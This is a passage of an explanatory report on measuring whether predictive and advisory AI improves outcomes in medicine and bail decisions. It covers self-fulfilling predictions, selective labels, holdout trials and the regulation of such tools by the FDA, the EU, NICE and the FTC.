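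Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) described this problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. It can lead a hospital to abandon a useful model or make it worse. An engineer who sees the fall in precision may retrain the model on the new records, in which most patients with the warning signs did well. The new version will rate such patients as low-risk, staff will stop treating them promptly, and the 20 will deteriorate after all. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes research in which using one model affected the later performance of others.

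Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated how a tool's effect on treatment distorts its measured performance in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026). When the software raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured precision was about 65% too low and measured sensitivity (the share of deteriorations that the software flags) was about 40% too low, even though the software's real accuracy had not changed.

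Ansari and colleagues also propose a correction, which adds back the events that the advice prevented. Suppose the 100 flagged patients are among 1,000 on the wards. The software raises the share of patients treated from 5% to 10%, and treatment prevents deterioration in 40% of those treated. The extra 50 treatments therefore prevent 20 deteriorations. Adding these to the 20 in the records gives 40 among 100 flagged patients, a true precision of 40%. But to make this correction, an analyst must already know how many deteriorations the software prevented, which is what the deployer wanted to find out. Without a randomized comparison, calculating that number requires assuming that the estimate of the treatment's effect is free of confounding, and they acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

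### When harm looks like success

Advice can also lead to less treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours are deadlier but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

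The following numbers are invented. Each group has 100 patients.

| | Survive six months before launch | Survive six months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60 (treated) | 60 (treated) |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 (treated) | 20 (not treated) |

The policy causes 20 additional deaths, yet the model scores better on a common measure of accuracy, the AUC. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because acting on the forecasts has raised the death rate among patients with the worse forecast.

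A rise in accuracy can be a good or bad sign, depending on who got treatment before the launch and who gets it now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work through the possible cases.

| Treated before launch | Treated after launch | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Those with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Those with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
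| Everyone | Those with a bad forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Those with a bad forecast | Harm | Benefit |

The first row shows the radiotherapy example. The table assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no characteristic and that the mix of patients stays the same, so few hospitals could rely on it. The team recommends the table only for checking past deployments for harm and considers a cluster-randomized trial the best test of safety.

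A calibration check, which compares predicted risks with actual ones, would reveal that something had changed, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. It would not show whether the cause was the policy or a sicker group of patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after launch only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Predictions that stay exactly on target for a year would therefore suggest that the software had no effect on outcomes.

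### The option not taken

The risk score in Dane County was the Public Safety Assessment. It uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial, and it flags a raised risk of violence. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. The judge can release the person on a signature bond, which requires no money, or set cash bail, which the person must pay to be released.

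A deployer can check predictions only against the outcomes that somebody's decision allowed to happen. If a judge releases a defendant on a signature bond, the records later show whether police arrested him again, but if the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. The same problem, known as selective labels, arises when a doctor sends a patient home without a scan.

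A judge can err by releasing someone who is then rearrested, or by setting bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Judges' errors are hard to count because the records show the first kind but never the second. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* shows that a randomized experiment can still measure how the AI's score changes the total number of errors.

| | Judge does not see the score | Judge sees the score |
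|---|---|---|
| Released, then rearrested | 18 | 17 |
| Released, not rearrested | 57 | 56 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 27 |

Let K be the number of people in each column who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows K, but randomization makes it the same on average in both columns. Without the score, judges set unnecessary bail for K − 57 people, and with it they do so for K − 56, so the score adds one unnecessary bail decision. It also prevents one release that would have ended in a rearrest, so the total number of errors stays the same. A court that monitored only the people it released would see their rearrest rate fall from 24.0% to 23.3% and might conclude that judges were making better decisions.

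The analysis used interim data from 1,891 first arrests. Showing judges the score did not detectably change their total errors or either kind of error. The method assumes that the score affects people only through the judge's decision, and that scores shown in some hearings do not influence decisions in others. The second assumption is doubtful if judges learn from the scores, although the team limited the analysis to first arrests partly to make it more plausible. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions, with tentative signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men.

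The team also estimated how the score would have done without a judge, though no hearing worked that way. Where the judge and the recommendation agreed, both made the same errors, which cancel out in the comparison. Where the recommendation was bail and the judge chose release, the outcome is on record. The outcome is missing only where the recommendation was release and the judge set bail, as happened in 89 of the 943 hearings without the score. The team could still set limits on the answer by assuming that all of those people would have been rearrested if released, or that none would. Even at the limit most favourable to the score, following it would have led to more unnecessary bail. The limits on total errors were too wide to show whether the score or the judges did better overall. Judges were clearly better only if one unnecessary bail decision counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as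 one release followed by a rearrest.

The final results covered hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that judges moved modestly towards the recommendations, but outcomes hardly differed. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of all cases with the score and 27% without it. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly.

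Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. One is that the score predicted badly, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. This evidence is subject to the selective labels problem, because it comes only from people who spent some time out of jail. If judges kept the riskiest people with high scores in jail, the score would look less predictive than it was.

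The other reason is that bail may deter hardly anyone. The team estimates that the judge's decision could change the behaviour of only about 5% of people. Among those who scored 5, the score changed a net 13% of decisions. If the people affected were typical, even in this group the score would prevent misconduct in only about one in 150 cases (0.13 × 0.05 = 0.0065). So a better score might have improved judges' predictions and still prevented very little crime. Other courts' results are similar, and a review by Dyevre (2026) in *Man and Machine* concludes that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

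### What a log has to record

The deployer can collect some of the data needed to estimate impact only before launch, by running the software silently, as in the negative control described earlier. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants whose AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing, when it ran silently. The infants' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the team dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests. An NHS evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, also hid the software's output from radiologists and other clinicians at first.

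Silent running, in which staff do not see the AI's advice, measures accuracy without the distortion caused by staff acting on that advice. It also records how staff treat high-risk patients without advice, but it cannot measure the advice's effect. According to research cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, there is no formal guidance on how to do silent running. Its results also go out of date as patients and treatments change.

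A deployer can keep the comparison up to date by continuing to run the software silently for a small random group after launch. In the example of the 100 flagged patients, this holdout group would remove the ambiguity in the measured precision of 20%.

| Deteriorate when staff see the alert | Deteriorate when the alert is hidden | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Accurate software, and the alert prevents half of deteriorations |
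| 20% | 20% | Less accurate software, and the alert has no effect |
| 40% | 40% | Accurate software, and the alert has no effect |

The hidden column measures accuracy, and the gap between the columns measures impact.

A small holdout can detect only large effects or effects on common outcomes. If a hospital's software flags 10,000 patients a year and hides the alert for 500 of them, the hospital can measure a fall in deterioration from 40% to 20% with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But if 2% of flagged patients die, the margin for deaths is about 1.3 points, so the hospital could miss even a halving of deaths. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to choose the size and demonstrates it on a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A larger holdout provides better data for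 updating the score, which helps later patients, but leaves more people without score-guided care now. The method is meant for updating the score safely, so a hospital that also wants to measure deaths may need a much larger group.

The log should also record what the user planned to do before the advice appeared, as in the Portuguese study of Ada. People often abandon such plans, but the holdout group shows how often they do so without advice. If 30% of people who see the advice abandon their plan and 22% of the holdout group do, the advice raised the rate by eight percentage points. Stating a plan may influence what people do, so it would be sensible to ask only a random sample of each group.

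Each log entry needs the model version, the exact wording, the alert threshold and whether the advice appeared on the screen. Without the version, an average over the year may combine a model that helped with one that did harm. If the software chooses between replies at random, the log should record the probability of each choice. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses past data to estimate how a different rule would have performed. Suppose a chatbot asks a random one in ten users with chest pain whether the pain is spreading. Counting each of those users ten times gives an estimate of what would happen if it asked every user with chest pain. The method cannot evaluate a question the chatbot never asked.

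The deployer has to link outcomes for everyone who was eligible, including people who never opened the advice. Follow-up messages in the chat are not enough, because users may be less likely to answer if the deployer withheld advice from them.

### Withholding advice

The main objection to a holdout is that it may harm the people in it. Ansari and colleagues argue that once clinicians rely on the software and it has become standard care, hiding its output can put patients at risk or leave them with less than their fair share of attention. A nurse who is used to alerts may assume that a patient without one is safe, which would leave people in the holdout worse off than if the hospital had never bought the software.

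The usual defence of withholding the software from a comparison group is that nobody knows which group is better off until a fair comparison has been made. At two of the hospitals in the kidney-alert trial, more patients died with the alerts than without them. In Dane County, people whose judges did not see the score were not detectably worse off. The defence is most convincing at launch, before staff rely on the software, and when the deployer could not have given it to everyone immediately anyway. It weakens as evidence of benefit accumulates, so the deployer should decide in advance when to review the results and when to stop the comparison.

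A holdout can end on schedule before anyone knows its results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from 3 January 2020 Dane County would provide PSA scores for all eligible defendants in custody, after two and a half years of randomization. The final report, which found that the scores had made no difference to outcomes, came four years later.

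A hospital that already has good evidence for its most urgent alerts can show those to everyone and randomize only the borderline ones, where the benefit is less certain. The results will then apply only to the borderline alerts.

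## The evidence that regulators require

Hospitals and companies that randomize their alerts mostly do so by choice. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have no general rule requiring companies to show that advisory AI improves patients' outcomes before selling it. Their rules mostly concern safety, accuracy and the seller's claims, and much advisory software falls outside them.

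### Clearance by similarity

Nearly all AI medical devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) process. The company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make the new product less safe or effective. Evidence that the product is accurate on stored scans or records is often enough to show this.

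Regulators compare the new product with an existing one, rather than with care that uses neither. For example, a program that flags bleeding on brain scans might find 90% of cases, but doctors would have read those scans just as quickly without it. A second program can get clearance by matching the first, and a third by matching the second, even though none of them has helped a patient.

A company with a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route, where it must show directly that the device is safe and effective. Most high-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) finds that a small number of De Novo decisions are the basis for a large share of later AI clearances.

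The public can see little of the evidence. Of the published summaries for the 691 AI devices on the FDA's list by July 2023, 47% omitted the study design and 96% omitted patients' demographic details. Six described a randomized trial, and three reported patient outcomes. The FDA's reviewers may have seen more than the summaries contain.

### Software that needs no clearance

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from the medical device rules, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to "rely primarily" on it (the law, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance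 Update*).

The FDA relaxed its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance treated software that gave one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). Software that estimates long-term heart risk from blood pressure, smoking and laboratory results can be exempt, but software that predicts an imminent event is a device (Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*).

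A tool like AI Consult, which comments on a clinician's notes, might therefore need no clearance in the United States if it explained its advice well enough. The exemption relies on clinicians to catch bad advice, but reviewers in the Kenyan trial seldom thought officers were justified in how they chose to follow or reject the advice they received.

The exemption doesn't cover software for patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says the agency's other digital health policies still apply to such software when it counts as a device. But one of those policies, on mobile medical apps, lists products for which the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules. The list includes questionnaires that use symptoms to suggest possible conditions or the right kind of clinic, as many symptom checkers do.

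A company can sell a wellness chatbot without giving the FDA any evidence if it keeps the product's claims and features modest. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the agency doesn't intend to check whether low-risk products for a healthy lifestyle comply with device rules, including the duty to report injuries. An app that coaches breathing can advertise that relaxation, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help people live well with migraine, but it can't claim to treat an anxiety disorder. It can suggest that a user see a professional, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call a reading abnormal. The FDA notes that a product isn't shown to be safe or effective just because the policy covers it.

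### What the FDA has asked

The FDA acknowledged some of these gaps in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a request for public comment. It said that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in use. It asked what companies and hospitals measure after launch, where their data come from and what prompts further evaluation. It did not ask about comparisons with patients who did not have the device.

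Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and in August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It covers software that generates text or images. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market yet used such software in a regulated way. The FDA proposes to judge risk by how strongly the software directs the user and how serious the consequences of an error would be. Explaining what angina is would rank low on the first scale, and telling someone with chest pain to stay at home would rank high on both.

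The evidence required would rise with the risk, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not specify how much each risk level would need. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for strong monitoring afterwards. The paper sets no policy, and Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. By the time RAPS published *GenAI*, the paper had received more than 500 comments offering a wide variety of advice.

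### Three devices out of 1,357

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. The main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 trials, a process measure in three, and a patient outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life in three. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 25 trials had 500 patients or fewer. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the authorized devices and three of the trials.

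These are probably undercounts. The team found registered trials mainly through links in the FDA's 510(k) summaries, some of which it could not open, so it would have missed trials that a company ran later or did not mention. The paper cites MASAI, a large Swedish randomized trial of AI in breast screening that used FDA-cleared software. But its table lists no single-country trials from outside the United States, so MASAI seems to be missing from the 34. The table also classes four of the supposedly prospective trials as retrospective. Even if ten times as many devices had been tested on patient outcomes, the share would still be only about 2%.

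A missing public trial doesn't show that a device is useless or harmful, or that the FDA was careless. Companies may hold unpublished studies, and the agency receives harm reports and other information after a device is released. Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie that he had expected little evidence but not a count of three, and the team added that the lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep" (AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*). Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, which may be no better tested.

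Some devices hardly need an outcome trial. If AI makes a scanner's images sharper, testing the images may be enough. The lack of an outcome trial matters much more for software that advises on who needs treatment, because accurate advice can still fail to improve outcomes if any later step goes wrong. A hospital that buys such software without a trial is guessing about its benefit, even if the software is highly accurate.

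It is hard to tell whether poorly tested devices fail more often. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices and found that companies had recalled 43 of them by August 2024. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one, and 7.2% for those where this information was missing. But companies also recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only products.

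After adjustment for this and other differences, devices with missing study information had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. The paper's summary still reports an increased likelihood of recall, because the team counted a risk as higher when the probability of an increase was at least 80%. Recalls are also a poor guide to bad advice, since a company recalls a product only after somebody notices the fault.

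### Europe and the United Kingdom

European device law comes closer to requiring evidence of benefit. A manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, a documented assessment of the clinical data on its device, and show that the benefits outweigh the risks. For most advisory software, an independent organization called a notified body checks the work. But the law defines clinical benefit to include outcomes related to diagnosis and effects on how clinicians manage patients, as well as better health.

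European guidance on software calls for evidence of a recognized link between the output and a medical condition, correct processing of the data, and clinically relevant results in the intended setting. A symptom checker can often meet all three requirements with accuracy studies. The FDA had guidance based on the same three elements but withdrew it on 7 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

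European manufacturers also have to keep collecting clinical data after release. Article 72 of the EU AI Act further requires providers of high-risk systems to write a post-market monitoring plan and to collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life. This monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The article doesn't require a comparison group, so a provider could comply fully without learning whether the system's advice changed outcomes.

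Like the duty to report serious incidents, Article 72 has arguably applied since August 2026. Both will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Device makers can include the new plan in the monitoring they already do.

British device rules derive from an older European directive, under which makers could certify much health software themselves. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what to use, expects more. Its evidence standards framework sorts digital health tools into three tiers, and the top tier includes software that diagnoses or guides treatment. Companies with tools in that tier should have evidence of effectiveness that supports the benefits they claim, and evidence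 that those benefits occur in practice. They should also agree on a plan for tracking performance. The claimed benefit can be better health or something else, such as saved staff time. The framework guides NHS purchasers and is not a condition of sale, so a company that sells an app directly to the public can ignore it.

### When a testimonial becomes an advertisement

A company may need evidence to advertise a chatbot even if it needs none to sell it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American advertising law, and its endorsement guides cover advertisements that show a customer's success with an important feature of a product. The FTC presumes that people will take such a result as typical, so the company must either have evidence that it is typical or clearly disclose what customers can generally expect. A disclaimer such as "results not typical" is usually not enough. For example,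 an advertisement quoting a typical Benecol reviewer would need to mention a fall in cholesterol closer to the much smaller one seen in trials.

A testimonial can mislead even when the result it describes is typical. If most of a chatbot's users would have recovered without it, a story about one user's recovery describes a typical result but also implies that the chatbot helped her. The guides require separate support for that claim, and under the FTC's guidance on health products, claims of health benefits generally need randomized controlled trials. A company may therefore need a trial to advertise a benefit that it didn't have to prove before selling the product.

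In 2015 the FTC took action against the sellers of two phone apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, who claimed the apps could assess the risk of melanoma from photographs of moles. MelApp's seller agreed to stop claiming that an app could detect melanoma unless tests in people supported it. But the FTC usually acts only after an advertisement has appeared, and it can't pursue every app. Its guides don't cover stories that users post on their own, unless the company pays for them or uses them in its marketing. A separate rule, in force since October 2024, bans fake reviews and paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive.

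### Trials before release or after it

Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to require evidence in three stages: tests on varied past data before clearance, prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and, afterwards, trials of at least 2,000 patients that measure patient outcomes. They argue that investors and insurers reward clearance whether or not patients benefit, so companies have little reason to run such trials voluntarily. The kidney alerts support their case because they seemed sensible and changed some of what doctors did, but still failed.

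Industry groups worry about the effects of requiring too much evidence. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber wants evidence requirements to match the risk, and it wants the FDA to count the harm from sending people to care unnecessarily as well as from failing to send them. It also asks for examples of when silent running would give the agency enough evidence.

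Outcome trials need not take years. The Kenyan trial enrolled its 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. A common objection is that companies change their models too quickly for such trials, and Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a version may be obsolete by the end of its trial. A trial can also compare people who have a service, including its updates, with people who do not. The result then describes the service instead of one version, although good results from one version could hide bad results from another. After each update, the company can repeat its accuracy tests to see whether the advice has changed. The FDA already lets some companies agree with it in advance on which changes they can make without a new clearance.

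The objection about size is harder to answer. By the usual formula, a trial of 2,000 patients has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 20% to about 15%. If only 2% of patients do badly, as in Kenya, the rate would have to fall to about 0.6% for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it. The proposed trials could work for alerts in very sick patients, but they would be too small to detect most realistic benefits of a symptom checker. If a study of 500 patients found no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 0.6%, or three in every 500.

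Delay also forgoes any harms the product would have prevented, and the expected loss depends on how likely the product is to help. Suppose a chatbot has a 70% chance of preventing 500 serious harms a year once everyone can use it, and a 30% chance of causing 500. A two-year trial would show which it does. Without a trial, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 500 − 0.3 × 500 = 200 harms prevented a year. After a trial, the chatbot stays on sale only if it helps, so the expected benefit is 0.7 × 500 = 350 a year. The table gives the expected number of harms prevented.

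| Policy | First two years | Each later year | Total after three years | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone, no trial | 400 | 200 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Small trial first, then release if it helps | 0 | 350 | 350 | 2,800 |
| Release to a random half, then decide | 200 | 350 | 550 | 3,000 |

If the product and everything learned from it become obsolete after three years, immediate release is slightly better than the alternatives. Over ten years it is by far the worst choice. If the odds were reversed, with a 70% chance of harm, the small trial would be best over either period. The argument about delay is therefore good for products that probably help, but weak when a product could easily do harm.

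Conditional approval lets a company sell a product while it collects the missing evidence. Similarly, German health insurers can cover an app for a year before its maker has proved that it helps. To keep the coverage, the maker then has to submit a comparative study showing either better health or an improvement in how care works. Several apps have lost coverage, though authorities can extend the deadline. NICE also recommends some promising technologies for NHS use while hospitals gather more data.

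A company given conditional approval might never produce the evidence. American drug makers were often late with the trials they were required to run after early approval, and in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that such a trial be under way before it approves the drug. Conditional approval of advisory AI would need a similar rule, with an expiry date and a comparison group from the first day, in addition to monitoring.

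Requiring evidence in stages makes sense if the stages depend on the risk and on how common the outcome is. A tool that reminds people to book a routine check could go on sale after accuracy and usability tests. Before wide release, a tool that tells people with chest pain to stay at home should go through a randomized trial that measures what people do with the advice. Linkage to hospital and death records should follow the trial. Fixed numbers of patients, such as 500 and 2,000, would be too many for some products and far too few for others.

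Randomized rollout is the most promising of these approaches for products that probably help, because people benefit while investigators learn. It works only if regulators or purchasers require it before everyone has the product. A small company may also have too few users for its own trial. Regulators could let makers of similar products share one trial, with a lottery deciding which hospitals get one of the products and which continue with usual care. Testing the products together is reasonable if they are similar enough for one to win clearance by comparison with another, but the trial should still check whether any product does worse than the rest.
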